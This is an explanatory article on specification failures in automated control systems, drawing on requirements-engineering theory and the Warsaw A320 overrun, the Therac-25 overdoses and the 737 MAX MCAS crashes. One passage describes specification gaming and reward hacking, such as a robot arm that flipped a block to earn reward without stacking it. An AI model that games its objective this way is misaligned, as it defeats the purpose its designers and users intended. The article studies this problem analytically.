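# Specification failures in automated control and trading systems

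## What a specification is and how it can fail

A control system is a device or program that reads measurements and acts on a process to keep it in, or bring it to, a desired state. Aircraft, hospitals, cars and power grids depend on such systems. A program that trades shares by rule works in much the same way, reading prices and placing orders. A specification failure occurs when a system does harm by following instructions that name the wrong goal, leave out something that matters, or rest on a false belief about the world. People usually respond to harm by looking for a defect, such as a wrong line of code, a failed part or an installation mistake, and in these cases they sometimes find none. Software engineers had a detailed account of specification failure by the mid-1990s. Researchers who train AI systems have since described a similar problem, specification gaming, in which a system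 satisfies its objective as written but defeats the purpose.

### The control loop

A room thermostat has the parts of every control loop. A sensor measures the temperature of the air beside it. A controller compares that reading with the temperature set on the dial. An actuator, in this case a relay, switches the boiler on or off according to the result. The process is whatever the actuator changes, which here is the room with its radiators, walls and windows. The loop closes because the heated air reaches the sensor and alters the next reading.

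Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C. A simple controller closes the relay to turn the boiler on when the reading falls to 19.5, and opens it to turn the boiler off when the reading rises to 20.5. The gap keeps the boiler from switching on and off every few seconds. The controller receives only the temperature reading and switches only the relay. If there is a lamp under the sensor, the reading may stay at 21 while the people in the room are cold at 16, and the boiler stays off. Every part is working, but the rule is about the sensor reading, and what the people wanted was a warm room.

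### Jackson and Zave's condition

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) provides the vocabulary for the gap between what a customer wants and what a machine does. A requirement is what people want to be true in the world once the system is running. A specification states what the system itself must do, in terms of its own inputs and outputs. Domain assumptions are beliefs about the world that must hold for a system that meets the specification to also meet the requirement. The implementation is what someone actually builds and installs.

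Jackson and Zave use the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The owner requires that entries never exceed payments. A programmer cannot implement this requirement directly, because the computer gets no signal when a visitor enters. It gets signals only when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can send signals to lock and unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave therefore set three rules for a specification. It may mention only events that the machine and the world share, it may constrain only events that the machine controls, and it may make the machine's actions depend only on what has already happened. To derive such a specification from the requirement, the developer relies on two facts about the turnstile: nobody can enter without pushing the barrier, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. Given those facts, software that counts coins and pushes and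 controls the lock accordingly will keep entries at or below payments. If a child can crawl under the barrier, the first fact is false, and entries can exceed payments even though the software meets its specification.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, puts the relation in one line:

E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that the right side follows logically from the left, so the specification and true domain assumptions must together entail the requirement. Jackson wants an entailment rather than a looser if-then claim because a reader should be able to deduce R from E and S with no further knowledge of the world. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) calls this condition the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula, and some university courses teach it under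 that name.

For the thermostat, let R be the requirement that the air in the room stays between 19 and 21 degrees on a winter day, and let S be the switching rule above. E must then include at least these assumptions: the sensor reads within half a degree of the room's air, a closed relay lights the boiler, the boiler heats the room faster than heat escapes through the walls, the room cools when the boiler is off, and all of this happens without delay. If the air cools to 19, the sensor reads 19.5 or less, so the relay closes and the air warms. If the air warms to 21, the sensor reads 20.5 or more, so the relay opens and the air cools. R therefore follows. Real rooms overshoot because there is always some delay. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the deduction stays valid but no longer applies to this house, because E is no longer true of it. An engineer can check the logic at a desk,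 but not whether E is true.

Some assumptions are safer than others. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde separates properties that hold by natural law from hypotheses that only tend to hold, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°C, and from expectations about what people will do, such as that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. His running example is a car that releases its handbrake when engine speed rises, since this suggests that the driver wants to leave. Engine speed also rises when the air conditioning starts, so the handbrake can release when the driver wants to stay parked.

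### The overrun at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people on board, ran off the end of the runway after landing at Warsaw in heavy rain as a cold front crossed the airfield. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw used the flight recorders to reconstruct the landing second by second in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

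An A320 slows down on the ground using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers or reversers that opened in flight could bring an aircraft down, so the designers put an interlock on both, a safeguard that blocks a dangerous action unless something confirms a safe condition. The safe condition was being on the ground, and the designers used wheel load and wheel speed as signs of it. The spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels of both were turning faster than 72 knots. The interlock on the reversers used only the compression condition.

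The crew had been warned of wind shear, an abrupt change of wind along the flight path, and had added about 20 knots to the approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also had a tailwind of about 18 knots at touchdown, against a limit of 10. The pilot held the right wing low to counter the crosswind, and the right gear touched the runway 770 metres past its threshold. The recorders registered the left gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, because until then the wings were carrying too much of the weight for the left shock absorber to close its switch. The spoilers and reversers stayed shut for those nine seconds, which used up 755 metres of a 2,800-metre runway. Wheel speed could not satisfy the rule instead, because the wheels had to be turning fast on both sides, and the Warsaw commission thinks the tyres were sliding on water, probably from the beginning of the rollout. The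 wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after the spoilers and reversers were released. (The commission gives two different conditions for the brakes, a wheel speed of 72 knots in one place and 0.8 of a computed reference speed in another.) The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, struck an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. The captain, who was in the right-hand seat checking his colleague's flying, and a passenger overcome by smoke died.

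In Jackson's form, the requirement has two parts. The spoilers and reversers must stay shut when the aircraft is in the air, and they must respond to the pilot when it is on the runway. The specification refers only to load and wheel speed. For it to satisfy the requirement, E must include the claims that load or fast wheels on both sides never occur in the air, and that one or the other always occurs promptly on the runway. Nothing at Warsaw contradicts the first claim, but the second was false for nine seconds, during a landing with one wing low, at high speed, on a film of water. The commission found the aircraft serviceable and reported that the braking systems started when their conditions were met, so there is no sign that the equipment departed from its specification.

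The commission named the crew's decisions, rather than the false assumption, as the cause of the accident. The crew did not react to a tailwind that their own instruments displayed, and they continued a landing that they could still have abandoned. The commission then said that design features limiting the use of the brakes, along with gaps in the operations manual, "also affected" what the crew did. It calculated that at the deceleration the aircraft achieved, it would have needed about 310 metres more to stop. The aircraft had covered 755 metres before the spoilers and reversers were free to work. This suggests but does not show that it could have stopped in time without the delay, since an aircraft whose wings are still lifting cannot brake at full strength, and earlier spoilers would have saved only some of the distance. The logic does seem to have removed a margin that a poor landing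 then needed. The crew could not override the interlock, and the commission asked the manufacturer to study whether an emergency override was possible.

Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, rewrote the crew operating manual's description of the braking systems in a formal notation, which helped him find ambiguities and gaps in the description.

### Four kinds of fault

Easterbrook's *What are requirements?* (2004) turns the framework into four checks. The first is whether the program, running on its particular computer, satisfies the specification. The second is whether the specification satisfies the stated requirements, provided that the stated domain properties hold. The last two are whether the developers found all the requirements that matter and all the domain properties that matter. Each check can fail, and the failures fall into four kinds of fault.

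An implementation error occurs when the built or installed system departs from its specification. For example, if an electrician wires the thermostat's relay the wrong way round, the boiler runs when it should be off. Jackson puts the accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, in this class.

When a domain assumption is false, a system can meet its specification and still fail to achieve its purpose, as with the lamp under the sensor and the A320 on one wheel. The assumption may have been true where the system was first used. Easterbrook imagines a door lock that opens with a password. It may work well in an office, where people keep their passwords to themselves, but fail in a care home, where residents forget theirs and share them.

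A specification has a wrong goal when it aims at the wrong thing. For example, a thermostat may hold the boiler water at exactly 60 degrees all winter while the house stays cold. A specification has a missing constraint when its goal is right but it permits something people would have ruled out. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that has to move a mug from one place to another. Its designer also wants it not to break the mug or the other objects on the table, but may easily forget to specify that. The distinction is not sharp, because one can always call "move the mug" the wrong goal and "move the mug without breaking anything" the right one. A workable test is whether adding a condition would fix the specification. If it would, a constraint was missing; if the target itself has to be replaced, the goal was wrong.

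Easterbrook checks whether the requirement follows from the specification and the domain assumptions. If every assumption is true and the requirement still does not follow, the specification either sets the wrong goal or leaves out a constraint, so the check does not add a fifth kind of failure. The specification failures are wrong goals, missing constraints and false domain assumptions. Implementation errors, the fourth kind, are not specification failures, however bad their consequences.

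One accident can show several of these failures at once, most simply because they concern different links and more than one link can fail. The Warsaw specification rested on a false assumption, and one can argue that it also lacked a constraint requiring that the crew always have some way to deploy the spoilers in an emergency. The case for a missing constraint is weaker, because an override would reintroduce the danger that the interlock was meant to prevent, and the commission asked only for an analysis of the idea.

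The label can also depend on where an analyst draws the machine's boundary. Van Lamsweerde notes that engineers may count sensors and actuators as part of the machine early in a project and later restrict it to the software. A broken temperature sensor is an implementation error if the machine includes the sensor, but if the machine is only the software, the fault makes the domain assumption that readings match the air temperature false. Both descriptions are valid, but an analyst comparing cases needs to use the same boundary throughout.

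A claim of specification failure is well supported only when there is independent evidence of what the system's instructions were and what people wanted from it. Jackson discusses a control-panel light that contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators needed the light to show whether a certain valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and the panel indicated that the valve was shut when it was open. Jackson says that someone implemented the requirement wrongly, and blames the lack of an explicit definition of "shut". But if the drawings showed the light wired to the magnet, the builder followed them, and the fault was a false assumption that the valve follows the current. We cannot tell which explanation is right without the drawings. This matters for any count of such accidents, because after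 the event an investigator can nearly always phrase the harm as a requirement that somebody should have written.

### Proxies and search

Wheel load at Warsaw and magnet current at Three Mile Island were proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people want or need to know. Rudner and Toner argue that machine learning forces designers to use proxies, because they have to write the system's objective as a mathematical expression. The objective is the quantity or condition that the system is set to achieve, maximise or maintain. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Applied to proxies, it means that a good measure may stop being good when it becomes the target. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the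 intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the block. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which a system trained on a reward signal exploits flaws in that signal.

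The robot arm and the A320 both met a stated condition without achieving its purpose. The A320's braking logic applied the same fixed test on every landing, and it took an unusual combination of weather and piloting for the test to give the wrong answer. The arm learned by trial, and its training favoured whatever raised the reward. This kind of search tends to find gaps between proxy and purpose that raise the reward, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. How often a fixed rule causes harm depends on how often unforeseen cases occur, but for a system that searches it also depends on how good the search is, so improving the algorithm can make the result worse even when the specification stays the same.

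## The Therac-25 investigation

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Jackson counts these accidents as implementation errors. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, complain that most earlier accounts also attributed them to a software error alone. Their article describes two programming mistakes in detail, but it also reports that the manufacturer left out safety hardware that had made one of those mistakes harmless on an earlier model. The case is therefore a good test of how clearly implementation errors can be distinguished from specification failures.

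### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 was a medical linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to make a beam that can destroy a tumour. It could treat tissue near the surface with the electrons themselves, or fire them at a target to produce X-rays that reach deeper tissue. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, had the commercial version ready in late 1982.

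A turntable with three positions sat between the accelerator and the patient. The electron position put scanning magnets in place to spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. The X-ray position put a target and a flattener, which evens out the X-rays, in the beam's path. Both positions had an ion chamber to measure the radiation. The third, the field-light position, used a mirror and a light to show the operator where the beam would fall. It had no ion chamber because nobody expected the beam to be on in that position.

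The flattener absorbs much of the beam, so X-ray mode needs about 100 times the beam current of electron mode to deliver a comparable dose. If the beam comes on at that current with the turntable in either of the other positions, the flattener is not there to weaken it. The patient's safety therefore depends on the turntable position matching the beam.

On earlier machines, electromechanical interlocks enforced that match. AECL had built two of these machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were versions of older accelerators that could run without a computer, and both kept the older machines' interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start. The software moved the turntable, read its position from three small switches and controlled whether the beam could come on, and AECL chose not to duplicate all the existing hardware interlocks.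 *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016), a paper on hidden assumptions in reused software, attributes part of the new model's lower price to this redesign.

One programmer wrote the software in assembly language over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program. AECL also borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode. The software's several tasks ran side by side and communicated through shared variables, values in memory that more than one task could read or change. According to Leveson and Turner, the tasks had no other real means of synchronisation. This design is prone to race conditions, faults in which the result depends on the order or timing of events that the program does not control.

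### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads, the rad being an older unit of absorbed radiation. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it, while the effect of a dose to a small area depends on the tissue. Leveson and Turner give these details of the six cases:

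| Date | Place | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | The patient lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rads | The patient died of her cancer in November; the overdose would have cost her a hip joint |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but probably much less than in the 1987 case | The patient needed surgery and skin grafts, and survived with minor disability |
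| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 rads | The patient became paralysed and died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000 rads in AECL's re-creation | The patient died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April of complications related to the overdose |

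These doses are rough estimates. Simulations of the faults at different clinics produced vastly different totals because the starting pulse rate set by the software varied greatly between machines.

The operators had little chance of noticing the overdoses. After a minor fault the machine paused, and the operator could resume by pressing P, up to five times in a row. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed P and tried again four more times. In the first Tyler accident the display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, because the beam was so intense that it saturated the ion chamber, which then gave a low reading. The operator pressed P, and the patient received a second burst as he was getting up to find help. The operator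 could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

### The unnoticed edit at Tyler

Both patients at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler were due for electron treatment, and the same operator entered both prescriptions. Each time she typed "x" for X-rays, as she did for most patients, then noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e". She pressed the return key to skip through the other entries, which were correct. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

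The software stored the choice of mode and energy in a two-byte variable. One task read the low byte and positioned the turntable. A routine called Datent, short for data entry, read the high byte and looked up the machine's operating settings. The fault developed as follows:

1. The operator enters X-ray mode and reaches the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task marks data entry as complete.
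2. Datent loads the X-ray settings and calls a second routine to set the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. The magnet routine runs a delay routine several times, because there are several magnets. The delay routine checks whether the operator is editing, but only while a particular flag is set, and it clears that flag at the end of its first run. After that it no longer checks.
4. Before the 8 seconds are up, the operator changes the mode to electrons and returns to the command line. The turntable task reads the new value and moves the turntable to the electron position.
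5. The magnet routine finishes. Datent finds data entry marked complete, hands over to the next phase and does not run again, so the X-ray settings remain in force.

The screen now showed an electron treatment and the turntable was in position for one, but the operating settings were for X-rays. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a software check that would have caught the mismatch.

A second contributing mistake was that the variable marking data entry as complete recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line, not whether it was still there. AECL fixed the first mistake by clearing the flag after all the magnets were set, and the second by adding a variable that showed when the cursor was away from the command line.

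The evidence for this sequence is strong because people reproduced the fault. After the March accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without producing the error message, and one of them reportedly told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. After the April accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, retraced the entries with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the error depended on editing quickly, so operators became more likely to trigger it as they became more skilled. With practice, Hager could produce it at will. AECL again failed to reproduce it until he explained that the typing had to be fast.

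### The skipped check at Yakima

The second Yakima accident had a different cause. The operator had moved the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, either with a button in the treatment room or at the console, to return the turntable to the treatment position.

While the machine waited for the setup to finish, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times. Another task checked the turntable's position only if a shared variable, Class3, was not zero. Set-Up Test added one to Class3 on every pass to keep it nonzero. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold no number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check.

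AECL concluded that the operator gave the "set" command at such a moment. Because the software skipped the check, it did not register that the turntable was still in the field-light position, and it turned on the full 25-million-volt beam with neither the target nor the scanning magnets in place. The steel mirror scattered some of the beam. AECL repaired the software by setting Class3 to a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding one. One guess, from New York University (NYU) lecture notes, is that the programmer had used a counter because adding one probably took less memory on that computer than storing a constant.

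The reconstruction is weaker than the one at Tyler. AECL's investigators could not reproduce the conditions on the machine, and they found the counter by reading the code after a week of checking the hardware. They did have physical evidence of the turntable's position. The operator had left a sheet of film under the patient, and it appeared to match film the hospital's physicist later exposed with the turntable in the field-light position. Leveson and Turner call the explanation "fairly well established", which seems about right.

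### What the 1983 safety analysis counted

AECL had analysed the safety of the Therac-25 in March 1983 using a fault tree, which starts with a hazard and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. If the analysts can assign a probability to each basic event, they can calculate one for the hazard. One box in AECL's tree was labelled "Computer selects wrong mode" and had a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or 4 in a billion. In another box, the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy was given as 10⁻¹¹. AECL's report did not justify either number.

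In the assumptions behind the tree, AECL stated that extensive testing had reduced programming errors and that the analysis excluded any that remained. It also stated that software does not wear out, and that execution errors come from faulty components or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The 4 in a billion figure was therefore an estimate of how often the hardware would fail in a way that selected the wrong mode. The Tyler accidents do not contradict it, since no component failed there. But anyone who read only the label on the box would have taken it for the chance that a patient would get the wrong beam.

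In Easterbrook's terms, AECL left out the first check, whether the program satisfies its specification, although it had given the program most of the responsibility for safety. Its quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Long use was a poor test of these faults. Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, pointed out that both occurred only if an operator acted within a very narrow window of time. In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, Leveson (1995) says that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

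### The same fault on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wanted to know whether the Therac-20 his centre used for teaching had the same fault. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. New students made many kinds of typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger experimented and found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses, which he traced to the error that AECL had found in the Therac-25.

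The Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam off when the fault occurred. The fault that contributed to two deaths in Tyler was therefore only a nuisance in Chicago, where it injured nobody. This comparison is the best evidence in the case for the value of the interlocks, because the two machines shared the fault but had different protective hardware. They differed in other ways too, but the protective circuits directly explain why the beam stayed off. The comparison covers only the Tyler fault, because nobody reported the Yakima counter fault on a Therac-20.

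*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) reaches a similar result by formal means. It represents each machine as a set of states and transitions and determines how far an operator can depart from the expected sequence before the machine becomes unsafe. The Therac-20 model tolerates strictly more departures than the Therac-25 model because its interlocks block the command to fire until the flattener has rotated into place. The paper shows that software could block the command in the same way. However, the modeled race follows a switch from electrons to X-rays, whereas the Tyler operator switched from X-rays to electrons. The model therefore supports the general point about interlocks but does not reconstruct the accidents.

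The Therac-20's hardware circuits also hid the fault so well that nobody recognised it until patients had died on the Therac-25.

### Repairs after each accident

AECL made its first repair after the Hamilton accident. The company suspected that one of the turntable's position switches had failed briefly, but it could not reproduce such a failure and told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. It changed how the computer read the switches and announced that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000.

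The hospital in Yakima had these changes installed in early September 1985, and its first overdose followed in December. Its physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was why the staff did not suspect the machine. The staff asked AECL about the injury in January 1986, only months after the company had investigated the Hamilton accident. AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

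In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that AECL fit a device to verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did so in January 1986. AECL did not install one. The bureau also wanted any dose-rate malfunction to end the treatment, so that an operator could not press P to resume it. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

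After the second Tyler accident, AECL told clinics to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and demanded a corrective action plan. They were still negotiating the plan when a sixth patient was overdosed because of a fault unrelated to the cursor key.

Leveson and Turner conclude that repairing each flaw as it came to light did not make the device safe. The first Yakima overdose supports this conclusion because it happened on a machine that AECL had already repaired and declared much safer. The second Yakima accident is weaker evidence because the clinics did not yet have the full set of repairs, which an AECL manager said would have prevented it. If he was right, it would probably have been prevented by a planned circuit that shut off the beam after one abnormally high pulse, whatever the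 software did, since the Tyler corrections concerned a different part of the program.

By February 1987 the FDA no longer trusted repairs to individual faults. The head of its radiological products division wrote that he was not convinced the software was free of other dangerous errors. The FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatments, and required a hardware interlock on the turntable. The final plan, in July, included that interlock, the pulse circuit and an independent position sensor of the kind the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier. It also called for correcting the known faults and making more than twenty other changes to the software.

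### Coding error or missing requirement

Leveson and Turner call the accidents "fairly unique" because coding errors contributed to them, whereas they attribute most computer-related accidents to faulty requirements. But AECL may never have written a specification for this software. In 1986 an FDA reviewer remarked on an apparent lack of documentation on software specifications. Without one, calling the faults coding errors requires inferring what the code was supposed to do.

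The inference is fairly safe here because the code contains evidence of the programmer's intent. The delay routine had an instruction to look for edits, which would make no sense if the programmer had wanted the software to ignore most of them. The program also had a routine for checking the turntable, and nobody would deliberately skip that check on one pass in 256. The repairs were small and left the purpose of the code unchanged. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) counts at least four "miscodes" in the Therac-25 that could cause an overdose, and uses the case to argue for independent checks of software that interprets DNA evidence.

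The Tyler accidents can be attributed to a missing safety requirement because, even with the coding error corrected, the software would not have compared the turntable's position with the beam settings. A rule that the beam may not run at X-ray current unless the target and flattener are in place would have prevented both accidents, so this counts as a missing constraint. The argument is weaker for the second Yakima accident, where the software did check the position but a coding error disabled the check. In that case, the machine lacked a second safeguard that did not depend on the first.

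The Therac-25 is a stronger example of a missing requirement than most accidents because the need for hardware interlocks was recognized at the time. Similar machines traditionally had them, including the Therac-20, and outsiders asked AECL to add an independent check of the turntable's position before four of the six overdoses.

If the machine under analysis is only the software, the missing interlock becomes a false domain assumption that the surrounding hardware would catch any error. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* describes the accidents this way and says that the Therac-20's clean record led people to regard its software as free of faults. The assumption about the hardware was certainly false of the Therac-25, but it is doubtful that AECL reasoned this way, since its quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the new machine contained Therac-20 routines.

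A different false assumption might concern the operator. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) models an operator who chooses a mode, confirms it and fires the beam. The modelled machine is safe under that behaviour, even if the operator presses "enter" repeatedly, but not if the operator selects the mode again. This is less convincing as history, because AECL gave operators a key for going back to change an entry and the software had code to detect such changes, so the designers clearly expected them. If the designers held a false belief about operators, it was about how fast operators could type.

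The failure is best described as a combination of two known implementation errors and an overall device design that lacked a constraint to contain them. The harm at Tyler required both the coding error and the missing constraint. The beam settings would have matched the turntable without the coding error, and the Therac-20's circuits would have kept the beam off despite it.

None of this involved a wrong objective. The prescriptions at Tyler were correct on the screen, and stating the desired dose more exactly would have changed nothing. The software did regulate quantities such as the dose rate, but neither fault came from a badly chosen target, and the software did not search for ways to raise a score. The low reading from the saturated ion chamber was a proxy that failed, and it misled the operator into pressing P. Nothing in the Therac-25 favoured an overdose, whereas in Krakovna and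 colleagues' example of the robot arm, training favoured the unintended behaviour because it earned more reward.

### Gaps in the record

Leveson notes in her appendix that no official body investigated the accidents as a whole. The FDA and the Canadian authorities dealt with the machine's defects and AECL's repairs. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from FDA memos, letters, lawsuit depositions and other documents, many of them not public. They looked for a second source for the more important facts, but warned that the documents might be wrong. Their account of the Tyler code comes from a description AECL gave the FDA, and they say it leaves some questions unanswered.

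Investigators could not obtain detailed information about how AECL developed the software or controlled its quality. The programmer left the company in 1986. AECL employees questioned in one lawsuit could not describe the programmer's education or experience, and the parties settled before lawyers could question the programmer. We therefore do not know whether the programmer misunderstood an instruction, received none, or made a slip.

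The clinics' evidence was also incomplete. At Marietta, the printout of treatment data was switched off. At Yakima in 1985, by the time staff recognised the striped burn as abnormal, they had thrown away the trays that might have explained it. The software kept no log that would show whether a sensor, the program or a motor had gone wrong.

Investigators tied only three of the six overdoses to a particular fault, the two at Tyler and the second at Yakima. Leveson and Turner think the Hamilton overdose was probably a software error as well, and Miller thought it was the same error as at Yakima in 1987, but no one has shown this. The causes of the Marietta overdose and the first Yakima overdose are unknown. An AECL manager testified that the company had found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode at the Marietta clinic in early 1985, months before the first overdose, and believed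 it had fixed the problem. Leveson and Turner could not determine whether that problem was related to the deaths in Tyler.

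## Investigations of aircraft and driverless-car accidents

Accidents involving aircraft and driverless cars are better documented than those involving the Therac-25, because the vehicles record what their sensors measured and what their computers commanded. US agencies can also question the companies that built the vehicles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of cars and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot require them.

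### Why Boeing added MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. The FAA (2020) explains in the summary of its review of the aircraft that at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air), the new engines made the control column lighter to pull than US regulations allow. Pilots reach such angles in very tight turns or close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The regulations apply even though airliners do not normally fly at such angles.

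Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight-control software. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder on the column to keep the nose up, which gave the column the required feel.

In the original design, MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to its earlier position. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches between the seats.

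The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS relied on one at a time and did not compare them, so a false high reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. If the reading was still high after the pilots used the trim switches, MCAS reset and moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released them. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position, so several commands could move it further than the pilots could counter by pulling on the column.

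### The two 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) presents the flight recorder's data, drawing on the preliminary accident reports. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's side also disagreed with those on the first officer's.

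After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for 10 seconds, about as long as MCAS takes to move it 2.5 degrees. The crew trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds after they stopped, the stabiliser moved nose-down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered these movements, but only partly for the last few.

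A different crew had flown the same aircraft on its previous flight, with the same 20-degree difference between the sensors. They too struggled with the stabiliser for a while, then noticed that it was moving by itself and used the cutout switches. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed at their destination.

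Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the total for the two accidents to 346. Soon after liftoff, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. After the flaps were retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of this movement and all of a second one, but the aircraft remained out of trim. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the recorder data suggest that they used them. With the motor off, they still had to pull on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which are possible only with the motor reconnected. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

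Neither the FAA nor the NTSB describes MCAS departing from its specification on these flights. It received a high reading and responded as designed. The specification relied on the domain assumption that a high reading meant a high angle of attack, much as the A320's braking logic at Warsaw relied on wheel load to indicate that the aircraft was on the ground. It also lacked two constraints, a comparison between the sensors and a limit on the total movement. The FAA evidently thought the goal of a heavier column at high angles of attack was sound, since it kept the requirement and Boeing kept MCAS.

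### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In its safety analysis, Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" event should be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The NTSB reviewed the analysis and found that the rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls and trim away the extra force on the column at once. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for one.

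Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. In its guide to flight tests, the FAA assumed that a pilot would act immediately to relieve a heavy control force, so it treated such a force as very brief for test purposes.

Boeing also tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. The engineers did not simulate a failed sensor, because they wanted to test the response to the movement whatever its cause. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off the stick shaker and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the problem was much less clear to those crews than to the test pilots.

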